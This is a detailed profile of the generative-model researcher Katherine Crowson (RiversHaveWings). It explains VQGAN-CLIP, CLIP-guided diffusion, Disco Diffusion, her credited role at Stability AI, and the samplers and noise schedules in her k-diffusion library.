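# Katherine Crowson (RiversHaveWings) on generative models, open releases and AI risk

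## Crowson's career and the models behind the work

Katherine Crowson, known online as RiversHaveWings, is a researcher and programmer who works on generative models, the AI systems that produce images, sound or text. In 2021 Crowson published notebooks (short programs that run in a web browser) that let anyone with a free Google account turn a sentence into a picture. Crowson later worked with EleutherAI, a research group that began as a chat server, and at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Crowson also wrote k-diffusion, a code library for generating images with diffusion models.

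At the start of 2021, the public had no good way to make images from text. OpenAI had published one model and withheld another, and outsiders including Crowson used the published model to approximate the withheld one. The best-known result was VQGAN-CLIP. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *VQGAN-CLIP* that more than a dozen commercial apps offered the method, and that people had used it over 10 million times on a sample of those apps.

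### The models

CLIP is OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. One half turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. If *u* is the image vector and *v* the text vector, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which runs from −1 to 1. OpenAI trained both halves together on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and adjusts the network to move each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of the other captions in the batch. The categories it learns can be surprisingly abstract. In *Alien Dreams*, a history of the first art made with CLIP, Snell (2021) mentions a single unit in the network that responds to images and ideas connected with Spider-Man. CLIP scores how well a picture and a text fit, but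 it cannot draw pictures.

Many of the image generators available in early 2021 were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which engineers train against a second network that classifies pictures as generated or real. A trained GAN is a function *G* that turns a latent vector *z*, a list of unlabeled numbers, into a picture *G*(*z*). A random *z* gives a random picture of the kind in the training data, and a small change to *z* usually gives a slightly different picture. A GAN of this kind takes no instructions in words, so a person who wants a particular picture has to search for a *z* that produces it. VQGAN, which Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer of Heidelberg University published in December 2020, uses a grid instead of the single list, and each cell of the grid holds an entry from a codebook that the model learned in training.

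A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many steps. To train one, engineers add noise to a clean image *x* and train a network to estimate *x* from the noisy version *x* + σε, where ε is random noise of unit variance and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. σ ranges from almost zero to values so high that hardly any of the image remains. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, computes the network's estimate of the clean image, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats this at lower and lower σ until the noise is gone. A conditional diffusion model also takes a caption or category as input. A latent diffusion model does all this on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result into pixels at the end, which saves a lot of memory and computing time. By late 2022, according to VentureBeat, diffusion had quickly displaced GANs as the usual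 method for generating images.

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces. If a developer releases them openly, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it. Developers who keep the weights private can still sell access through a website or a programming interface, and can later cut that access off. Open weights can come with different terms of use, even within one company's products. Black Forest Labs, a startup founded by members of the original Stable Diffusion team, makes the FLUX image models. As Simon Willison noted in 2024, the company released its smallest FLUX model under the permissive Apache 2 licence, offered the weights of the next one for non-commercial use only, and kept the weights of its "pro" models private.

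A base model is a language model that has been trained on a large body of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions as an assistant. Given the first lines of a letter, it will continue the letter. EleutherAI's early models were base models. The group released the weights of two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March 2021, and later released the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Base models became part of Crowson's work only after her first image notebooks.

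### What the public could use in January 2021

On 5 January 2021 OpenAI released the code and weights of CLIP. The same month it announced DALL-E, a model trained end to end to produce images from text, and showed sample images but did not release the weights. Crowson and Biderman's group wrote that the model reportedly had 12 billion parameters and that its authors had refused them permission to study it. OpenAI later published one component, which compresses images into discrete codes and decodes them again but does not read text.

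An outsider in January 2021 therefore had access to CLIP, which could score how well a picture matched a sentence, and to a handful of public generators that could make pictures but did not accept text. Free computing was also available through Google's Colab, which runs notebooks on remote machines, some with graphics processors (GPUs), and requires only an account.

According to Snell, people on Twitter took one day to combine the two kinds of model. They searched a generator's latent space for pictures that CLIP scored highly against a chosen sentence. At this stage Snell singles out the artist Ryan Murdock, who posts as advadnoun, and a user called quasimondo, but not Crowson. Within a couple of weeks Murdock had released The Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to a generator named BigGAN. Its pictures were stranger and less precise than DALL-E's samples, and Snell saw the approach as a hacker's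 attempt to reproduce what DALL-E had promised.

### Notebooks and EleutherAI

Crowson appears in Snell's history around early April 2021, when both Crowson and Murdock were experimenting with VQGAN in place of BigGAN. The switch immediately changed the images, which Snell thought were less like paintings and more like sculpture.

The contribution statement in the 2022 paper credits Crowson with the idea of joining VQGAN to CLIP and with leading the development of the approach. In the acknowledgements, Crowson and colleagues say that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time, did not release it, and declined an invitation to become a co-author. Two people probably reached the same idea independently, which is not surprising because the parts were public and the method already existed for BigGAN. Crowson more clearly deserves credit for making a working version public, in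 April 2021.

EleutherAI was by then nine months old. It began in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. The paper *EleutherAI* (2022), which recounts the group's history, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields, many of them without conventional credentials. They wanted the public to be able to use and study a model as capable as GPT-3, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. In 2021 Connor Leahy, one of the founders, said progress was slow because everyone had day jobs and worked on the project in their spare time.

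EleutherAI's July 2021 retrospective describes the group's art channel as a neglected part of its server that became active only after CLIP was released. Its examples include a painting-like ocean scene by Crowson. By then, a bot on the same server had used the group's idle GPUs to make over 35,000 images for anyone who typed a request.

Crowson's independent work is hard to separate from EleutherAI's. Snell credits the VQGAN images to Crowson's personal Twitter account, while EleutherAI, in its second retrospective, calls VQGAN-CLIP a model "we developed back in spring 2021". The published paper lists Crowson's affiliation as EleutherAI. Both descriptions can be right, since the group had no firm boundary between members and visitors and did much of its work in public channels.

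On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released diffusion models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later Crowson had a way to steer them with CLIP, known as CLIP-guided diffusion, which EleutherAI attributes to Crowson alone. The group's members then began to train their own image models. According to the retrospective, "Katherine and JD were very busy training models and reading new papers" in the early months of 2022, when new techniques arrived almost weekly.

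### Stability AI

Stability AI, which Emad Mostaque founded in 2020, had far more money and hardware than a volunteer group like EleutherAI. Most of the EleutherAI members with experience of text-to-image models took jobs there. EleutherAI's retrospective covers these moves in its chapter on April to July 2022 but gives no date for Crowson's. The company let its new staff publish their work as open source, and Crowson kept collaborating with people at EleutherAI, but the research gradually moved off the group's server. Later in 2022 Stella Biderman, who was reorganising EleutherAI, persuaded Crowson to run a k-diffusion project there publicly.

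The main evidence for Crowson's standing at Stability AI comes from two announcements. The first, the *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August 2022, opened the first version of the model to researchers shortly before the public release. It calls Crowson "our lead generative AI developer". According to the company, Patrick Esser of the video-software firm Runway and Robin Rombach of the CompVis group at LMU Munich, formerly at Heidelberg, led the work on the model and built on their own earlier research on latent diffusion. The company says that the model combines the latent diffusion design with "insights from the conditional diffusion models" by Crowson, as well as from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and "many others".

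This credits Crowson with influence. The announcement does not identify the insights or the models they came from, and it lists Crowson's contribution alongside two systems whose developers did not work on Stable Diffusion. VentureBeat repeated the credit in nearly the same words a few months later, so its article is not independent confirmation. The CompVis and Runway researchers designed the latent diffusion model, and calling Crowson a creator of Stable Diffusion would go beyond what the company claimed. Crowson also drew on work by Esser and Rombach, who had built VQGAN, the generator in Crowson's 2021 notebooks.

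Stable Diffusion took far more computing power to develop than VQGAN-CLIP, which needed no training and ran on a single free GPU. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Before the public release, over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with it. The finished model still fitted on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, so people could use the released weights at home.

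Version 2.0 followed in November 2022, barely three months after the first (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* again credits version 1 to Rombach and Esser, with support from EleutherAI and from LAION, a non-profit that assembles public training data. Rombach had by then joined Stability AI, which wrote that Rombach was "now leading the effort with Katherine Crowson" to create its next generation of media models. This is the strongest statement of Crowson's seniority in either announcement, but it concerns future models. The post credits LAION with developing version 2.0's new text encoder and a Stability AI team called DeepFloyd with providing the release's training subset. It does not link Crowson to any component of the release.

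Crowson and many others also co-wrote an October 2022 paper on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links to images with their captions. It is hard to tell from the author list who did which part of so large a project. Stability AI drew the core training set of Stable Diffusion from this collection. A new model based on CLIP rated the images for beauty, building on scores from early testers, and the company used these ratings to choose which images to keep. EleutherAI also lists a 2022 conference abstract by Zach Evans, Scott Hawley and Crowson on generating musical samples from joint text embeddings, which are vectors of the kind that CLIP computes for captions.

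### After Stable Diffusion 2

From 2023, Crowson's public uploads shifted towards language models. In April 2025, her profile on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, held four models, all from 2023 and 2024. Three were repackaged versions of other developers' base models: OpenLLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B, and a compressed copy of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The fourth was an evaluator built on OpenLLaMA. Crowson also continued image research, as the profile links to a January 2024 paper on the Hourglass Diffusion Transformer, an image model.

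Crowson's current employer is uncertain. In June 2026, Crowson's Hugging Face profile listed no job but showed membership of several organisations on the site, including EleutherAI and CompVis. Membership lets a person share files under an organisation's name and is weak evidence of employment. Since Crowson's first notebooks, EleutherAI has become a non-profit institute with 15 full- and part-time staff. It develops safeguards for open-weight models and works on public datasets and training code.

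## Steering image generators with CLIP

Crowson's first notebooks use CLIP to search for an image that matches a sentence. VQGAN turns a latent vector into an image, and CLIP scores how well the image matches. Both are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change to each number in the latent vector would change the score. The program makes the changes that improve the score, decodes the new vector and repeats. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

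### VQGAN-CLIP step by step

To make a new image, the program starts from random pixels. To edit an existing image, it starts from that image. VQGAN's encoder turns the starting picture into a grid of latent values, *z*, and the program then repeats four steps:

1. It replaces each cell of the grid with the nearest entry in VQGAN's codebook and decodes the grid into a picture.
2. It takes many random crops of the picture and distorts each one with flips, shifts of perspective, changes of colour and added noise.
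3. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the program measures how far that vector lies from the vector of the text.
4. The program averages these distances, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the average changes fastest) with respect to *z*, and moves *z* the opposite way.

The distance in step 3 is the squared spherical distance. If θ is the angle between the image vector and the text vector, the distance is θ² up to a constant factor, so a smaller value means a better fit. Crowson and colleagues add a penalty on large latent values, which gives the full loss:

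Loss = *L*<sub>CLIP</sub> + α · (1/*N*) Σ *z*ᵢ²

Here *L*<sub>CLIP</sub> is the average distance, *N* is the number of latent values and α sets the weight of the penalty, which decays during the run. The paper's experiments used Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into updates, with a learning rate of 0.15 and 400 iterations.

The crops and distortions deal with noisy gradients. CLIP's score for a single image can improve through tiny changes that have little to do with the subject. A picture of a waterfall still shows a waterfall after a flip or a change of tint, so averaging over many versions favours changes that affect what the picture shows. When the team tried the distortions one at a time, affine distortions (shifting, rotating, scaling) reduced clutter and duplicate objects, perspective shifts made the geometry more consistent, and noise helped separate the foreground from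 the background. They judged these effects by eye from example images.

The penalty on *z* deals with patches of unwanted texture, which remained even with the augmentations, by pushing codes that carry little information towards zero. Earlier versions of the method had instead optimised a probability distribution over the codebook for each cell, which was too slow for interactive use and tended to settle on particular codes too early. Daniel Kornis, a co-author, developed the penalty, so the method in the 2022 paper is a team's refinement of Crowson's original idea.

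The same loop can handle several prompts by adding up their losses, and it can protect part of a picture by setting the gradient to zero there. Many users stopped a run early, painted over the faults and restarted from the edited image. Others adjusted the wording of their prompts. According to *Alien Dreams*, a member of EleutherAI's server discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine", which refers to a video-game engine, made the pictures look much more realistic.

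### Ratings and running costs

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well images from four systems matched 12 prompts. They told the raters to score a worse picture that matched the prompt above a better one that didn't. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI, averaged 3.3 when CLIP steered it and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate scoring model. minDALL-E, an independent and much smaller imitation of DALL-E, averaged 2.7. VQGAN-CLIP came first on 11 of the 12 prompts.

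The team showed raters the best of five images from GLIDE and minDALL-E but only the first image from VQGAN-CLIP, which gave the rival models an advantage. The choice of prompts may have favoured VQGAN-CLIP. The team wrote them from experience with such models, although they did not know how each model would respond to them. Many of the prompts name an artist or a medium, such as "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh", and the team write that they were aiming for good art rather than photorealism. The paper does not give the number of raters or the spread of their scores.

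The rivals were also weak versions of the systems they represented. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a main model of 3.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI kept private. The public GLIDE model had 300 million parameters, and OpenAI had removed pictures of people from its training data. minDALL-E had 1.3 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as DALL-E. Both public systems were still larger than VQGAN and CLIP together, which had 227 million.

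The ratings are decent evidence that, in early 2022, VQGAN-CLIP followed artistic prompts better than the other models the public could run. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that it outperformed DALL-E and GLIDE, because the team had no access to the full versions of those models. EleutherAI is more modest in its own list of releases, saying that the results "tend to be worse" than those of models trained for the task but cost orders of magnitude less.

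VQGAN-CLIP saves on training but is slow to run. The table shows the team's timings on a V100, a data-centre GPU, and the break-even points calculated from them.

| System | Seconds per image | Training (GPU-hours) | Images before it costs less than VQGAN-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 188.3 | 0 | – |
| minDALL-E | 16.3 | 792 | about 16,600 |
| GLIDE (public version) | 9.7 | 19,200 | about 387,000 |

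Each minDALL-E image saves 172 seconds, and training took 792 hours, or 2,851,200 seconds, so the time saved equals the training time after 2,851,200 / 172 ≈ 16,600 images. The paper gives about 15,800, a difference too small to matter. For GLIDE, it gives about 384,000.

More importantly, the calculation counts the training of minDALL-E but not that of CLIP or VQGAN, which other groups had already trained. Someone who downloads minDALL-E doesn't have to train it either, and for that person it is faster from the first image. The zero in the table matters most to a group that wants to swap parts and try new designs without a training budget, which is the use that Crowson and colleagues stress. By contrast, a large commercial service that generated 10 million images with minDALL-E would have made about 600 times the number needed to break even.

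Free access also meant a longer wait. The authors say that a run takes under three minutes in a Colab notebook, but they measured 935 seconds, more than 15 minutes, on a K80, the GPU they say a free account could easily get. They kept memory use below 11 gigabytes so that the program would fit on it.

### Murdock, Crowson and the spread of the notebook

Much of this loop was already in Big Sleep, Ryan Murdock's earlier notebook for BigGAN. The code in Weights & Biases' *Image Generation Based on Abstract Concepts Using CLIP + BigGAN* shows that Big Sleep used 128 crops per picture. The description of Crowson's VQGAN notebook on Replicate, a site that hosts models, credits Murdock with the original BigGAN method. PyTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, written by developers who built on the notebook, says Murdock's work inspired it.

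Accounts differ over who first paired CLIP with VQGAN. A residency biography, Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, says Murdock did, while the 2022 paper credits the idea to Crowson and calls Murdock's version simultaneous. Both accounts come from interested parties. The paper cites two Twitter posts in which Murdock describes working with CLIP and VQGAN. Their ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, date them to 4 and 6 March 2021. Murdock was therefore experimenting openly several weeks before Crowson's notebook became public in April, but the posts don't show when Crowson began.

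Crowson's notebook soon had many variants, and sites such as NightCafe and Wombo Art offered the method to people who had never used a notebook. Researchers used the same framework to make images from sound and to design materials. Crowson and colleagues also report sales of over 500 NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) for images made with it. They do not explain how they counted the 10 million uses on commercial sites, but that figure is more reliable than the "a billion times" in EleutherAI's retrospective, which was a joking aside.

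### CLIP-guided diffusion

In July 2021 Crowson applied the same idea to OpenAI's new ImageNet diffusion models, using CLIP guidance to produce images outside ImageNet's categories. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI had written in the model card that it was willing to release the models because they could not produce such images.

Instead of optimising one latent vector, the program steers each step of the diffusion process. From the current noisy image *x*, the diffusion model estimates the clean image *x̂* and proposes a slightly less noisy image, whose average value is μ. The program takes crops of *x̂*, has CLIP embed them, and calculates the distance *d* between these vectors and the text. It then finds the gradient of *d* with respect to *x* and shifts the proposal:

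μ′ = μ − *s* · Σ · ∇ₓ*d*

Here Σ is the variance of the noise at that step, and *s* is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly CLIP steers the image. The program samples the next image from a distribution centered on μ′ and repeats the process. Samplers take this step differently, but the guidance works in much the same way.

CLIP learned from clean pictures, and an early *x* is mostly static, so CLIP scores the estimate *x̂* instead. *Basic disco diffusion with masks* (htoyryla, 2022), a modified copy of a later notebook, scores a mixture of the two. The mixture is almost all *x̂* at high noise, and the share of *x* rises as *x* becomes cleaner. Further penalties discourage speckled textures and colours outside the valid range. *clip-guided-diffusion* (afiaka87), a packaged version of Crowson's notebook, defaults to 1,000 steps with 16 crops per step.

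Diffusion probably helped because the model pulls the image back towards what it learned from photographs after each CLIP adjustment. In VQGAN-CLIP, little except the decoder and the penalty on *z* keeps the picture plausible while the optimiser improves the CLIP score. A diffusion model also settles the overall layout while the noise is high and adds detail later, which should make scattered, repeated objects less likely.

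The evidence that diffusion gave better results than VQGAN comes mainly from people who used both. The hobbyist chrissarmstrong (2021) found the diffusion images more expressive and coherent. With a sped-up version of the notebook, an ordinary gaming card (a GTX 1070) made one 256-pixel image a minute but did not have enough memory for 512 pixels. The hobbyist typically generated 50 or 100 images from one prompt and kept 5 to 10% of them.

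CLIP-guided diffusion had a low yield, and each step requires a pass through the diffusion model, a pass through CLIP for each crop, and a backward pass through both networks to compute the gradient. According to Replicate's *CLIP Guided Diffusion* page, generation can be unstable, some captions need their own guidance and smoothness settings, and GLIDE-type models are much faster and more reliable.

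OpenAI's GLIDE team suspected that the public CLIP model guided generation poorly because the intermediate images were unlike its training data. They trained a version of CLIP on noisy images and found that it compared well with Crowson's approach without using her crops and extra penalties.

The GLIDE team also used Crowson's notebook to test the safety of their own release. When they replaced the notebook's public ImageNet model with the public GLIDE model, it could produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, even though they had filtered people and several hate symbols out of GLIDE's training data. The missing knowledge came from CLIP, whose training data nobody had filtered in this way. But the notebook produced images of roughly the same quality with the ImageNet model, so releasing the filtered GLIDE added little to what people could already do. The experiment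 is good evidence that testing a model alone can miss what it does in combination with another.

### Disco Diffusion

Disco Diffusion, a notebook popular with artists, began as an edited version of a notebook by Crowson, who is credited in it as the original author. Its licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the software, includes Crowson's copyright notice from 2021. Disco Diffusion took its guidance loop from Crowson's notebook, along with one of its two image models, a 512-pixel diffusion model that Crowson had fine-tuned.

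Crowson's "secondary model method" followed in November 2021. The normal procedure sends the gradient back through the large diffusion model at every step. In the secondary method, the large model still does the denoising, but a separate, lighter network estimates the clean image for CLIP to score, and the gradient goes back through that network alone.

Other people added most of what made Disco Diffusion a tool for artists. Daniel Russell found settings that worked in 15 to 100 steps instead of 1,000. The artist Somnai built the interface and the first animation features, and released version 1 on 29 October 2021. Adam Letts added 3D animation the following February. Contributors were still fixing the notebook at the end of 2022, according to the changelog of *disco diffusion*.

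### Training without captions

CLIP guidance avoided training but required a lot of computation for every image. Crowson and John David Pressman, who posts as JD-P, also worked on a model that moved the computation back into training and kept the amount low. It relies on CLOOB, a relative of CLIP that produces unusually close vectors for a picture and its matching text, with a similarity of about 0.9.

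During training, CLOOB converts each picture into a vector, and the diffusion model learns to rebuild the picture from noise using that vector as a guide, without any captions. To generate an image, the user types a prompt, CLOOB converts it into a vector, and the program gives the model this text vector in place of an image vector. This works because CLOOB's text and image vectors are so close together. CLIP's are further apart, and DALL-E 2 used an extra network to translate between them. CLOOB makes that step unnecessary, as Weights & Biases' *Fine-Tuning CLOOB-latent-diffusion* explains.

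CLOOB itself learned from captioned images, but the diffusion model could then be trained without captions, so a hobbyist could use a folder of unlabelled paintings. In *CLOOB Conditioned Latent Diffusion*, JD-P reports that training a model with 1.2 billion parameters took about five and a half days on eight A100 GPUs, or 44 GPU-days. The public GLIDE model took 400 GPU-days. JD-P attributes a roughly tenfold reduction in compute to latent diffusion, so CLOOB did more to remove the need for captions than to reduce compute.

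### Classifier-free guidance

Developers mostly replaced CLIP guidance with a method from Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one diffusion model both with and without a condition such as a caption. The GLIDE team did this by replacing 20% of the captions with blanks during fine-tuning. When such a model generates an image, it estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the caption *c* and once with a blank ∅. The program then exaggerates the difference:

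ε′ = ε(*x*, ∅) + *s* · [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*, ∅)]

With *s* = 1, this is the ordinary captioned estimate. Higher values strengthen the caption's effect on the image but usually reduce variety. The program no longer needs crops, an outside scorer or a gradient calculation during generation. However, the method requires a model trained with captions or some other condition, and OpenAI's ImageNet model in Crowson's notebook was unconditional.

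The GLIDE team compared the two methods on their full model. They collected 1,000 pairwise judgements on realism and another 1,000 on fit to the caption, then converted them into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The table shows the scores rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Realism | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 83 | 111 |
| CLIP guidance | −73 | 29 |
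| No guidance | −89 | −106 |

Under the Elo formula, these gaps mean classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on realism and 62% on fit. The test used OpenAI's specially trained CLIP, so its CLIP guidance was probably stronger than the version in Crowson's notebook.

CLIP guidance raised the images' automatic CLIP scores much more than classifier-free guidance did, but people thought its images matched the captions less well. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the guidance was finding images that scored highly without matching their captions better, and the human ratings fit that explanation. The same problem can affect any method that optimises an image directly against CLIP, including VQGAN-CLIP, though its crops and distortions make it harder to get a misleadingly high score.

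Crowson and colleagues' raters had preferred GLIDE with CLIP guidance, by 3.3 to 2.3. The two results are compatible because OpenAI tested its full model on captions of everyday photographs, while Crowson's team tested the small filtered model on mostly artistic prompts. CLIP had learned about painters and styles that the filtered model had probably learned little about, and guidance used that knowledge to steer the images. Developers needed CLIP guidance less once they had large models trained on captioned art.

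*No Training, No Problem* (2024) calls classifier-free guidance the standard way to improve conditional diffusion models. CLIP remained in use as a text encoder. Stable Diffusion takes CLIP's encoding of the prompt as an input but does not use CLIP to score the picture. Direct CLIP guidance is still used where no model trained on captioned images is available. For example, *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) works from a single picture and restyles it with prompts such as "Cubism" by applying CLIP's gradient to the estimated clean image at each step.

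## Samplers and pixel-space models: k-diffusion and the Hourglass Diffusion Transformer

Guidance changes what a diffusion model estimates at each step, while a separate procedure, the sampler, sets the noise levels and how far the image moves each time. Crowson's k-diffusion library provides many samplers through one interface. AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion at home, took most of its samplers from the library. The library also contains the code for the Hourglass Diffusion Transformer, an image model that works directly on pixels.

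### One set of samplers for many models

Researchers often published a diffusion model together with its own sampler and noise schedule, all derived from the same theory. Karras, Aittala and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) that these parts are largely independent. A sampler needs only the network's estimate of the clean image, written *D*(*x*, σ) for a noisy image *x* at noise level σ. The team tested this on three models that other groups had trained. With a new step rule and schedule but no retraining, the models needed 7.3, 300 and 3.2 times fewer network evaluations to produce high-quality images.

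Crowson's *k-diffusion* (2022) implements that paper in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning toolkit. Stable Diffusion does not supply *D* directly. Its network estimates the noise ε, expects an input scaled to a roughly constant size, and identifies noise levels by their position *t* in a fixed list. The library's wrapper converts between the two conventions:

*D*(*x*, σ) = *x* − σ · ε(*x* / √(σ² + 1), *t*)

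The wrapper finds *t* by looking up σ in the list and interpolating between neighbouring entries. Other wrappers cover OpenAI's diffusion models and Crowson's earlier ones, so a sampler written once works with all of them. An interface can add guidance at the same point by combining the captioned and blank estimates into a guided *D* and passing that to the sampler, whose code stays the same.

### Euler, second-order and ancestral samplers

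The simplest sampler uses Euler's method. It computes a slope and follows it to the next noise level, σ′:

*d* = (*x* − *D*(*x*, σ)) / σ

*x*′ = *x* + *d* · (σ′ − σ)

Suppose one pixel has the value 8, the network's estimate for it is 2, and the noise level falls from 4 to 3. The slope is (8 − 2) / 4 = 1.5, so the new value is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. The distance to the estimate shrinks from 6 to 4.5, in the same proportion as the noise. A single step to zero noise would land on the estimate, but at high noise the estimate is a blurry average of many possible pictures, so the sampler takes many steps.

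Euler's method treats the slope as constant during a step, which is only approximately true. Halving the step size cuts the error per step to about a quarter. Heun's method, a second-order sampler, takes the Euler step, computes the slope again at the end point, and then redoes the step with the average of the two slopes. With this method, halving the step size cuts the error per step to about an eighth. Each step needs two network evaluations instead of one, but Karras and colleagues found that Heun's method matched Euler's quality with considerably fewer evaluations in total.

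Other samplers in the library save evaluations or use them differently. DPM2 computes its second slope partway through the step, at the geometric mean of the step's starting and ending noise levels, and uses that slope for the whole step. LMS needs only one evaluation per step because it combines the current slope with up to three earlier ones. DPM++ 2M also needs only one, and extrapolates from the last two estimates of the clean image.

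An ancestral sampler steps below the target noise level and then adds fresh noise to get back up to it. With the library's default setting, a step from noise level σ to σ′ goes down to σ′²/σ before adding noise. From 4 to 2, for example, the sampler goes down to 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73, which brings the total to √(1 + 3) = 2. The "a" in "Euler a" stands for ancestral.

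Fresh noise makes the result depend on the number of steps, so the picture can keep changing as a user adds steps. McCormick (2023) compared grids of Stable Diffusion images and found that those made with the Euler a sampler were striking but inconsistent across settings, which makes a picture harder to refine. They also seemed to have more faults in their details, such as hair tucked into an eyepiece. This was one user's judgement by eye, based on what McCormick describes as limited experience.

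Karras and colleagues tested the effect of added noise more systematically, with a sampler that adds a little noise before each step. The noise helped correct errors from earlier steps, but adding and removing too much of it gradually erased detail with every dataset and network they tried. They suspected that the networks remove slightly too much noise, because training on squared error pulls estimates towards an average. Any added noise worsened results with the team's own model of the small CIFAR-10 pictures, but their model of the more varied ImageNet pictures still benefited from it.

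In February 2023 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, relayed a related observation from Crowson that adding noise to a bad finished sample and denoising it again does not repair it. In Gwern's paraphrase, the images come out looking bad and "weirdly smooth". Gwern attributes this to the network having been trained on real images with noise added, not on its own faulty output. The smoothness also fits the NVIDIA team's suspicion about over-denoising, and both explanations could be right.

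### The Karras noise schedule

The sampler also needs a list of noise levels. For *N* levels, numbered from *i* = 0, Karras and colleagues use

σᵢ = [σ<sub>max</sub><sup>1/ρ</sup> + (*i* / (*N* − 1)) · (σ<sub>min</sub><sup>1/ρ</sup> − σ<sub>max</sub><sup>1/ρ</sup>)]<sup>ρ</sup>

and then a last step to zero. In other words, they take the ρ-th root of the highest and lowest levels, space the roots evenly, and raise them to the power ρ again.

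This example uses ρ = 7 and five noise levels from 14.6 to 0.03, about the range of Stable Diffusion. The seventh roots of the endpoints are 1.467 and 0.606, and the three evenly spaced values between them are 1.252, 1.036 and 0.821. Raising all five to the seventh power gives the middle column below. The other columns show two alternatives for the same range.

| Level | Even spacing | Karras, ρ = 7 | Equal ratios |
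|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 10.96 | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 7.32 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the Karras column the drops are 9.79, 3.53, 1.03 and 0.22, so the steps are closer together at low noise, where the sampler works out the fine detail. With even spacing, a single step would take the image from a noise level of 3.67, where noise still hides most of it, to almost clean. Setting ρ = 1 gives even spacing, and with very large values of ρ the ratio between successive noise levels becomes nearly constant.

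The NVIDIA team chose ρ = 7 by experiment. They calculated that ρ = 3 spreads the numerical error almost evenly over the steps, but values between 5 and 10 produced much better images. Errors near the end of sampling apparently degrade the image more visibly than errors at the start.

The team chose this value using 32×32 and 64×64 pixel images, so although it is a sensible default for Stable Diffusion, it may not be the best. Researchers at NVIDIA's Toronto AI Lab later optimised schedules for particular models and samplers, and these beat earlier handcrafted schedules in almost all their experiments. The researchers saw the most potential in runs with few steps.

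### How function names became menu options

AUTOMATIC1111's interface contains a list that pairs each menu entry with a k-diffusion function. A user posted a modified copy of the file on Hugging Face as *Upload sd_samplers_kdiffusion.py*. Its main list has 17 entries for only 11 functions, because six functions appear twice, once with the Karras schedule. Some examples:

| Menu entry | Function in k-diffusion | Noise schedule |
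|---|---|---|
| Euler a | sample_euler_ancestral | the model's own |
| Heun | sample_heun | the model's own |
| DPM++ 2M | sample_dpmpp_2m | the model's own |
| DPM++ 2M Karras | sample_dpmpp_2m | Karras |

A person who picks "DPM++ 2M Karras" is therefore using Crowson's implementation of one research group's step rule and another's schedule. According to Stable Diffusion Art's guide *Stable Diffusion Samplers*, essentially all the samplers in AUTOMATIC1111 come from k-diffusion, except DDIM, PLMS and UniPC. ComfyUI, another interface, offers the Karras schedule as a separate component.

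The shared design also made it easy for users to add samplers. The person who posted the modified file added one called "DPM++ 2M alt", which enlarges the stored estimate by up to 15% as the run proceeds. It took about 30 lines of code, and the file includes no test of whether it improves the pictures.

### What Crowson devised and what Crowson implemented

Other people developed most of the methods in the library, and Crowson's comments in the code usually identify the source. The schedule and the Euler and Heun functions implement an algorithm from Karras and colleagues. DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++, the source of the "DPM" names, come from Cheng Lu and colleagues. LMS applies the linear multistep method, a standard technique for solving differential equations. Ancestral sampling was in use before k-diffusion.

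DPM2 has a better claim to be Crowson's own. A code comment describes it as "inspired by" DPM-Solver-2 and the Karras algorithm, so it combines two published methods in a new way. According to the README of a fork of *k-diffusion*, it produces better samples than the Karras algorithm for the same number of network evaluations, but the README gives no measurements. The wrappers and the use of the same inputs for every sampler were probably more important for users, because they let an interface adopt a new method by adding one line to a list.

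### The Hourglass Diffusion Transformer

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion compress images, which loses fine detail. Crowson, Baumann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this loss in *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* by passing an image through a standard encoder and decoder. The loss limits the quality of generated images and hampers editing, which requires a faithful copy of the original. The team wanted a transformer that could work at high resolution without compression.

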